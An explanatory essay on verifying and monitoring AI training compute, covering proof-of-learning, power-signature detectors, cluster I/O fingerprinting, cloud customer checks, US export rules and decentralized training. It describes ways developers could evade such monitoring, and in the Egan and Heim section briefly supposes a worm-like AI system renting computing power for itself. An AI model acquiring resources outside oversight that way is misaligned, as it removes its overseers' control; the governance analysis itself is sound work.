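Shavit took the idea of rerunning short stretches of training from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Only the real trainer should be able to produce a convincing history of the training. Inspectors have a harder problem, because the developer they are checking knows the true history and might be willing to spend more on a false one than on the training itself. Shavit therefore required that a check accept true transcripts with high probability and run within a set time, and that producing a false transcript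 that passes take longer than a second, much larger amount of time. No existing method met this standard. The existing checks relied on rules of thumb, and other researchers had already fooled the original proof of learning.

Inspectors do have some advantages. The developer has to hand over the transcript without knowing which tests the inspectors will run, and they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. They could also require the developer to submit a hash of the training data and settings before the run begins. This is harder for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its training data during the run.

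Another approach is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. These cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a trusted cluster. In 2023 Shavit judged them far too slow for long training runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes progress since then, including zkDL and Kaizen, two systems that prove the training of neural networks. It also explains that training is harder to prove than inference because the proof has to cover the gradients (the corrections computed at each step), the training algorithm's internal state and the random choice of data, which make it much larger.

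*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., October 2026) still described proving the full training process as requiring too much computation to be practical for large language models. In its method, the developer instead commits to a fixed set of weights for the finished model and proves how well that model does on text sequences used for the audit. The benchmarked operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The amount of computation does not depend on how long the training lasted.

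That would help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but not a limit on training compute, because the proof contains no information about how the developer produced the weights.

### Telling training from other work

Data-center chips also run climate models and other scientific software. Shavit knew of no easy way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, so he accepted that owners would have to keep some chips outside the logging scheme. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that owners let them monitor, although governments could press owners to enroll more over time.

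By 2026 there was evidence that software can recognize AI training when nobody is trying to hide it. The April 2026 survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this achievable with cooperative cloud providers, but notes that nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. According to the survey, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model.

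Two studies later in the year, summarized in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), did test disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current a GPU draws and identified training with 97% accuracy on model families their software had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU, using readings from the chips' own sensors. Detection stayed high for most of the disguises they tried but fell as low as 43% for some that the software had not learned.

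Kimpson checked whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared, rather than looking for signs of training. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built his software using only recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was reading prompts, generating text or idle. The software then flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

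This is the best result so far, but it comes from a single GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. None of the disguises was designed to beat this detector. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips raise one together, as they should during a large training run.

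An alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. Kimpson's detector reacted the same way to training and non-AI work. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. His method avoids having to define training only because the operator must declare everything the chip does and let inspectors record a sample of each kind of work. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Other faults in the recordings can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble, so he recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with real training.

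Another option is to make large-scale training impractical on chips meant for other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the flow of data in and out of a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a training run across many groups. They think this would take only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

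### Measuring a whole cluster from outside

The most ambitious recent proposal monitors the building instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The inspectors can later pick any hash and request the original data, which goes to a secure facility where a separate system repeats the computation to check whether the declared work produces that output.

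As in Shavit's plan, inspectors need to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction m of the records is false, k random checks have a 1 − (1 − m)^k chance of finding at least one false record. For example, if one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is.

Much of the design deals with mistrust between the two sides. Shavit's firmware works only if both sides trust the chipmaker, which would be hard for rival governments. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust by using optical splitters, passive parts that divide the light in a fiber. Each side gets its own copy of the signal and can use it to check what the other side's equipment is doing.

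Repeating a computation exactly has also become easier. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a model rerun with the same hardware, software and settings can already produce output identical to the last bit. The Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this with its V4 model in April 2026.

They intend the device for existing data centers with 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has demonstrated the hardware yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second that one typical link at the edge of a data center carries. Similar equipment has reached 100 gigabits per second in other uses. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

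The device only shows what enters and leaves the cluster, so a secret training run could still take place inside as long as its results stayed there. Cankaya and colleagues plan to add similar devices to the links between chips. The approach also depends on guards or cameras to make sure the building has no other connection to the outside.

### Chips already sold

In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of data-center chips already in use, many without the security features his plan requires. He hoped these chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them, and in one sense they do. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading type of chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release, so the A100 is probably near the end of its time at the frontier. But manufacturers have shipped millions of newer chips since then, and the problem grows each year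 that governments wait.

Some newer chips have relevant features, such as a check at startup that the firmware is genuine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They doubt that current chips could resist a determined government, and say that insecure ones might need replacing. For existing hardware, they see more promise in separate devices that inspectors attach to the chips or their network cables. These could support what they call compute accounting. The operator declares all the work its chips have done, inspectors rerun part of it, and power meters or similar sensors help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place, leaving no spare capacity for a secret run.

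This too needs years of development. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed open problems that included detecting false training records, building clusters that both sides trust, and predicting how much power a given job should use. They expected that it would still be possible to get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress on such problems.

Some simpler measures could begin much sooner. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count the chips in declared data centers right away and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Baker and colleagues also suggest programs to protect whistleblowers and interviews with staff, neither of which needs new technology. How well these two measures would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a secret training run and how loyal they are to their employer.

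## Monitoring large clusters and cloud customers

A regulator that watched only the largest clusters, and the companies that rent them out, could start without the firmware and the complete directory that Shavit's inspections require. It could ignore single chips mainly because one chip is too slow for a large training run. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that rate, it would need about 10,700 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Anyone who wants to finish such a job within a few months needs tens of thousands of chips, and has to buy or rent them from someone.

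Heim thought this left very few organizations to watch. In his June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he estimated that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. Training runs of that size cost less than $10 million. His registry would have started at 5,000 chips. That many H100s could train a model the size of GPT-4 in about five months, but would need more than two years for 10^26 FLOP. The registry would therefore have listed nearly everyone who could train a frontier model of 2023 in a reasonable time, and perhaps some firms with no plans to do so.

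### What a cloud provider can see

Heim wanted to work through cloud providers because a regulator could then deal with a few of them instead of every AI company. Providers can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government has much less control over an exported chip. Because customers have no physical access to the hardware, a provider can reinstall the firmware after each rental, which would make it harder to sabotage any monitoring features in the chips. Heim thought companies might take part voluntarily at first, and that governments could make the scheme compulsory later.

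Monitoring is difficult because cloud providers know little about what their customers do. Heim gave the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud even though Amazon competes with it in video, because Netflix trusts that Amazon cannot see what it does there. A provider mostly sees how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. Heim thought this information was already enough for much of the monitoring.

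Chip-hours give a rough count of operations. An H100 running at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a provider that assumed full speed would record 10^26 operations after 28 million chip-hours. At a more realistic 30% of full speed, the customer would need about 94 million chip-hours. A regulator would have to decide which assumption providers should use, and that decision alone could change the threshold in chip-hours by a factor of three.

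Chip-hours also do not show which work was the training run. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment before and during training, so their total use can be two to four times that of the run itself. A company that runs a chatbot without training any models accumulates chip-hours too. Network traffic may help distinguish the two uses. Sastry and colleagues point out that clusters used for inference constantly exchange data with the internet, while training clusters typically read data stored nearby.

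### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim modeled the duties of compute providers on those of banks. They suggested setting the first threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected more developers to reach it as training runs grew.

A provider cannot always tell in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because customers can keep buying more time. Egan and Heim therefore proposed warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached 100% without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. Most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer, and the provider already knows about most orders worth tens of millions of dollars because its sales team usually negotiates them.

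For customers above the threshold, providers would have to:

- record the company's name, legal status, address, directors and senior managers, and check them against government registries;
- identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or at least 25% of it;
- ask what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it;
- watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run finished models;
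- report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government;
- keep records of whom they served and whom they turned away.

The risk profile could include a listing on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unclear sources of money, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than current frontier models need. Egan and Heim add that an AI system that spreads like a computer worm might try to rent computing power for itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity could help stop it.

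Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Department of Commerce to write the rules with industry, review the threshold and enforce the scheme. It could order a provider to suspend a customer, and would impose fines large enough to deter violations. The history of banking suggests that such fines are important. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade after 1972, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim also suggested paying whistleblowers and spot-checking customers, which would be feasible because there would be so few customers to check.

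Checks in one country could drive customers to another. Egan and Heim hoped to limit this by starting with allies that host many data centers and eventually creating an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, but Egan and Heim preferred to begin with diplomacy.

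They acknowledged several gaps. Some dangerous models need too little computing power to reach any sensible threshold. Providers cannot easily verify what customers tell them, especially when they sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing the customer's data. A new government unit would also know less than the companies it supervised, which could let those companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Compliance can also be expensive and still fail to catch everyone. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, and criminals still hid behind shell companies. A scheme for a handful of cloud customers should cost far less, but it could become similarly expensive if the threshold came to cover ordinary businesses.

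### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month Egan and Heim published their paper. The order called for reports from AI developers, reports on large clusters and checks on foreign cloud customers.

| Who had a duty | What triggered it | What the duty was |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the government and share safety test results |
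| Owners of large clusters | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Report the location and total computing power |
| American cloud providers | A foreign customer training a model with more than 10^26 operations on such a cluster | Report the training run |
| Foreign resellers of American cloud services | Any foreign customer opening an account | Verify the customer's identity and keep records |

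The last two duties depended on regulations that the Commerce Department still had to write. The order set compute thresholds for the reports but not for the identity check, which would have covered foreign customers of any size. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), resellers would have had to record how each of these customers paid, and when and from which internet addresses they accessed the service.

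The thresholds for the cloud reports were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them. They differ from thresholds in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which base a developer's obligations on its model's training compute but do not monitor hardware.

The 10^20 figure is a theoretical maximum speed, equal to that of about 100,000 H100s at 990 trillion operations per second each. At 30% utilization, those chips would perform 3 × 10^19 operations per second and take about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations. The two thresholds fit together well, because the smallest cluster that an owner had to report could complete the smallest reportable training run in that time.

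The definition counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their bit length. Since many AI chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, a strict reading would cover a cluster of about 50,000 H100s. The limit to a single data center left a bigger gap. If a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, both buildings would fall under the threshold when counting 16-bit operations, however well the company connected them.

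Sastry and colleagues used the order to show how few people such rules would affect. They wrote that enough cloud computing for a model of 10^26 operations would cost "no less than $100 million". The calculation in their footnote, however, prices GPT-4:

(2 × 10^25 FLOP) ÷ (990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3) ≈ 18.7 million chip-hours

18.7 million chip-hours × $5.60 ≈ $105 million

The same inputs give about $520 million for 10^26. The published sentence is still true as a lower bound, but it understates the cost about fivefold. The footnote also uses a discounted three-year reservation price, although the sentence refers to on-demand prices, which are normally higher. Both corrections support the paper's conclusion that no individual, university laboratory or start-up would be operating at that level. The hourly price matters just as much, though, and if it fell to $2, the same run would cost about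 $190 million.

### What became of the cloud rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report their large AI training runs. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on 20 January 2025. The order's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now marks it as defunct. The revocation did not affect an order Trump signed in 2021 directing the department to make cloud providers check the identity of account holders.

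Since then, American policy on cloud customers has mostly concerned China. Export controls restrict the sale of chips, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips abroad. Members of Congress tried to close this gap as early as July 2023 with a bill to ban such remote use. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that it would push Chinese customers to other suppliers, while a provider that kept them could see how much computing power they used and cut off their access if necessary.

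A later bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access, and has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. That is much weaker than Egan and Heim's compulsory reporting, and a provider would have to weigh each report against the risk of losing a customer.

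The January 2026 policy on chip exports to China also contains a KYC requirement. The version in the Federal Register requires the recipient to run "rigorous" checks to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely. But the recipient may be in China, where American officials would have little chance of verifying those checks.

In March 2026, the press reported on a much broader draft from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have scaled the requirements for chip exports around the world to the size of the purchase. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes three levels, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent:

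| Size of purchase | Reported requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A limited exemption |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Approval from the US government before applying for a license |
| More than 200,000 for one organization | Security guarantees from the host country's government, and investment in American AI |

Fudan University expected even the small purchases to involve customer checks and perhaps tracking of the chips' location. For the middle level, it expected that buyers would have to accept visits from American officials and disclose who would rent the computing power. It inferred some of these details from existing export rules, and the draft was never officially published.

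Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help keep technology from spreading to the wrong places but found its worldwide scope too broad. That scope made him suspect that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his suspicion, since it would not help anyone learn how a buyer used the chips. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position on exports. On 13 March, eight days after the first reports, the Office of Management and Budget listed the draft as withdrawn.

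The November 2026 rule on remote access, which did take effect, also requires data centers to find out whether anyone in China, Macau or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A provider that sees only which chips a customer uses and for how long would have to rely heavily on the customer's word that it is running such a system.

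The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The government had never enforced the rule.

The next table converts the thresholds into H100s. It assumes that Heim had H100s in mind and that a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast, as Nvidia's 16-bit specifications indicate. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at each threshold would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization.

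| Threshold | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 760 | 14 years |
| Heim's large orders | 1,000 | 11 years |
| March 2026 draft, lower limit | 2,500 | 4 years |
| Heim's registry | 5,000 | 2 years |
| Executive Order 14110 | 100,000 | 39 days |
| March 2026 draft, upper limit | 500,000 | 8 days |

The threshold in the November rule is about 130 times lower than the one in Biden's order. A data center just above it could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time, but several together might, and even one could run finished models for many users. A government has reason to set the threshold this low if it wants to deny computing power to a rival, but not if it only wants advance notice of frontier training runs, in which case it would collect many reports it didn't need.

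KYC also depends on providers being honest. Days before the November rule, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News reports that authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. If the suspicion is correct, asking Megaspeed for its customers' names would have achieved little without an independent way to find its chips.

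### A customer who splits the job

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split larger ones into several smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try it. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer splits a run of that size equally among ten providers. Each would record only 10% of the threshold, well below the first warning. But each would also have a customer renting 10,000 H100s for 39 days, at a cost of about $52 million. To keep each order to 1,000 chips, the developer would need a hundred providers.

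Making the ten clusters work together over slow connections would also be a serious technical obstacle, but the developer could avoid it by using the providers one after another. For a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it could rent 100,000 H100s from one provider for about 15 days, save the partly trained model, and continue at a second provider and then a third. Only the saved files would have to move between providers. Each provider would record 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 50% warning, for an order worth about $210 million. Counting each customer's operations would not detect this, but a threshold for the speed of the rented cluster would detect it at the first provider.

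Egan and Heim's main solution was for providers to share information. American antitrust law may restrict this because the providers compete, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance or Congress to protect the sharing by law. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

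That works only if the customer uses the same name with every provider, and a developer could set up a different shell company for each one. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to report their real owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers can still ask customers who owns them, though they now have less information to check the answers against.

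The November 2026 rule makes it harder to split a job because its threshold is low and it counts linked data centers as one. A Chinese developer that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 separate data centers, each below the threshold.

### A company that owns its data center

Google and Meta own much of the hardware they train models on. Under Egan and Heim's broad definition of a compute provider, such companies might have to keep records on themselves, but Egan and Heim left the details to further research and thought the president would probably have to grant new authority. Executive Order 14110 addressed this more directly by requiring reports from both model developers and the owners of large clusters. Now that the order has been revoked, none of the federal measures described above covers an American company that trains a model in its own data center in the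 United States.

A company's own report is weak evidence, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite a figure of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would use about 128 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. They also cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator could look for undeclared data centers of this size in building permits, power contracts and satellite images, although these would not show whether a building held AI chips or ordinary servers.

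This works much less well at lower thresholds. Heim's 5,000 chips would need only about 6.4 megawatts, and hundreds of data centers are bigger than that. A regulator would probably need sales records or a chip registry to find an undeclared cluster of this size.

### A government cluster

If a government agency rents from a commercial cloud, the provider can, at least in principle, apply the same checks it applies to any other customer. When the agency owns the cluster, every scheme in this section has the same weakness, because the reports go to the government. The Commerce Department could keep a list of federal clusters, but the list would not reassure another country, or citizens worried about what their own government was training.

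Sastry and colleagues warn that disclosure may be particularly sensitive for government data centers, especially military ones. Even a list of companies' clusters would attract spies, because it would show how much computing power a country has and where it is. Yudkowsky wanted his moratorium to make no exception for governments, but KYC cannot enforce that. To check compliance, other countries would need their own intelligence or the right to send inspectors.

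In the 2023 interview, Heim mentioned a more radical possibility, in which countries could set up a "compute bank" modeled on proposals for an international nuclear fuel bank. A new international agency would run a group of data centers and decide who could use them to develop frontier models. A government that trained its models there would have to show the agency at least how many chips it used and for how long. It would also have to trust the agency with its military secrets. The governments with the largest clusters have the least reason to join.

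## Did consumer hardware matter for frontier training?

The narrower proposals all leave an ordinary gaming PC alone. The first reason their authors gave for this comes down to three premises:

1. The gravest risks come from frontier models.
2. Frontier models need very large training runs.
3. Very large training runs need data-center chips.

If all three claims are true, a government that watches only data-center chips will see the training runs it has most reason to worry about. Only the claim about chips distinguishes gaming cards from data-center chips, and most of the new evidence since 2023 concerns that claim.

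### Why training needs fast links

A developer can divide a training run among many chips in three main ways. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and works through different training examples. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the model so all the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers of the network and passes its results to the chip with the next layers, as on an assembly line. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a single layer, so the chips have to combine partial results many times in each step.

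Large runs mix these methods. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Tensor parallelism stays inside one server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, while the other methods use the network between servers, which carries tens of gigabytes per second. Every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

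In the standard comparison, from Shavit (2023), an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, while an RTX 4090 can exchange only 64. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over a home internet connection if the participants exchanged full 32-bit corrections after each of about 235,000 steps. The first two rows of this table apply the same calculation to Shavit's figures.

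| Link | Speed | One exchange | All exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 gigabytes per second | 6 seconds | 16 days |
| RTX 4090 | 64 gigabytes per second | 84 seconds | 7.5 months |
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 8 days | 5,000 years |

A real cluster spreads this traffic over many links, so the times are useful only for comparison. The H100's link is 14 times as fast as the RTX 4090's, but the RTX 4090's is about 8,500 times as fast as the home connection. The cards' location therefore affects transfer speed far more than their type does. The figure of 900 gigabytes per second also slightly overstates the H100's advantage, since it applies only within a server, and links between data-center chips in different servers are much slower.

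Gaming cards have other disadvantages. An RTX 4090 has less than a third of an H100's memory, so a developer needs more cards to hold the same model and has to move more data between them. Shavit added that data-center chips generally use less energy for the same work.

### Ten thousand laptops

Balwit considered a more extreme version of the idea in Asterisk. She estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took as much computation as 10,000 MacBook Pros could perform in a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, whereas training GPT-3 probably cost between $4 million and $12 million when it came out and would have cost less than $1 million by 2023.

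For this to work, each laptop would have to sustain about 12 trillion operations per second all month and never wait for data. Balwit knew this was infeasible and used the example only to show how much computing power was involved. But she then imagined 600,000 volunteers lending their laptops for a single night. The volunteers already own the laptops, so the price of the hardware would hardly matter. She pointed out that about a million people mine Bitcoin even though Visa handles payments more efficiently.

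The internet connection would still be too slow for the plan to work. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and by Epoch AI's method, a single exchange of corrections at 60 megabits per second would take about 52 hours, which is longer than the volunteers could spare their laptops.

Balwit concluded that decentralized training was inefficient but might become viable, especially for Chinese laboratories that could not buy the best chips. She thought intelligence agencies could probably detect such an effort, since it would require either many participants or large purchases of older chips and networking equipment.

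### Unused or unusable?

The researchers mostly distinguished between saying that nobody trained frontier models on gaming cards and saying that nobody could. Shavit wrote that nearly all large runs used data-center chips, but he cited early research suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips was possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. He suggested that if such training became practical, governments could look for data centers regardless of which chips they contained, regulate the high-capacity switches needed to network gaming cards, or fit the cards themselves with monitoring hardware.

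Sastry and colleagues were just as cautious, writing that "no foundational facts rule out" training on many linked gaming GPUs and that the loss of performance might not deter someone motivated enough.

So the claim that large training runs need data-center chips was about cost. A company that can buy H100s has little reason to use gaming cards, but one that can't might have good reason to. The export controls of 2022 put companies across China in that position.

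### A stockpile of gaming cards

IAPS studied exactly this case in the report on consumer GPUs that also examined their legal definition. The study probably dates from 2024, since it urges Congress to approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025. The researchers reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing, and simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035 under three scenarios:

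- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally while trying not to provoke stricter controls.
- With massive investment, they spend heavily and still have broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because the United States would react, and used it as an upper bound.
- With improved enforcement, they can import fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some.

IAPS found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. Because high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs, they offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035.

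By those figures, a buyer could get at least ten gaming cards for the price of one data-center GPU, and together they would train more than three times as fast. Ten cards would still be faster even if the H100 were six times as fast as an RTX 4090, as Nvidia's specifications for the usual training mode indicate. The advantage shrinks once the buyer has to pay for networking, buildings, engineers and electricity. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts and an H100 700, so three gaming cards use nearly twice as much power as the H100 they replace.

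IAPS concluded that the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, and within five years to train a model with as much compute as it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. A rough calculation supports both points. If 100,000 RTX 4090s ran at 30% of their usual training speed, they would perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4 in about 47 days. The cards would cost $160 million at their original retail price of about $1,600 each. They would need more than three years to match the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

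Such a cluster would use about 45 megawatts for the cards alone. A registry of data-center chips would not include it, but a regulator who searched for large power users might find it.

These were forecasts, and Chinese developers have since found other ways to get computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total computing power. With IAPS's threefold difference in speed, that would equal around two million gaming cards, about as many as IAPS thought an ambitious stockpiler might collect in a decade.

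IAPS said that demand for gaming cards would depend on smuggling, foreign cloud services and the supply of Chinese chips, and it expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own chips. That part of the study has held up well. Its estimates of what a huge stockpile could do remain untested, because nobody is known to have built one. Chinese developers would have more reason to build one if the United States became much better at stopping smuggling and blocking access to foreign cloud services.

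### Training over the internet

Gaming cards spread across thousands of homes would be far harder for a regulator to find than cards in one warehouse. But they would have to work together over the kind of slow connections that make Balwit's laptops impractical for training. Engineers have made a lot of progress on making this work.

One approach is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging results. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the quality loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI calculates that if this trend continued, 10,000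 participants would need six times as much compute as a normal data center to get the same result.

Participants can also send less each time by rounding the numbers, or by transmitting only the largest corrections and saving the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these methods to make each message more than 146 times smaller. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), the largest collaborative training run over the internet at the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through a blockchain network. The model came close to the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Llama's 65.6%, but scored 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than Llama on five of the other six tests.

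The largest training run over the internet required each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. Each participant needed a copy of the whole model, whose weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits, as much memory as six RTX 4090s have. Training takes several times more memory. So the run shows that developers can train without a shared data center, but it provides little evidence about gaming cards. Every participant would have appeared in Balwit's registry.

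The best evidence on gaming cards comes from Pluralis Research, which trained Pluralis-8B between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues split the model's layers into seven stages, so each machine had to hold only part of it. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines working on the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights in the background, instead of pausing training to synchronize all of them. The run used its computing power 63% as efficiently as a centralized run on H100s, although participants joined 669 times and left 607 times.

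Pluralis calls its contributors' hardware predominantly consumer GPUs, but only 55% of the 330 contributed machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s. Another 22% had the L40S, which is a data-center card, and the rest had professional workstation cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times more than a typical gaming PC, so many were probably servers. At most about 60 contributors took part at once, alongside 44 machines that Pluralis ran itself.

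The run was also very small. This table compares it with other runs, in order of size. The figure for Covenant-72B uses the common rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, over the internet | 16,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s, over the internet | 8,300 |
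| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Data center | 1,600 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Servers with at least eight B200s, over the internet | 1,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Data center | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Data center | 1 |

Pluralis-8B used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3. Pluralis trained it on about 100 machines in 40 days. Matching GPT-4's compute in the same time would have taken about 68,000 machines, and matching Grok 4's about 1.7 million, assuming that the system stayed equally efficient. The gap to the frontier is probably larger, because companies have trained newer models since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

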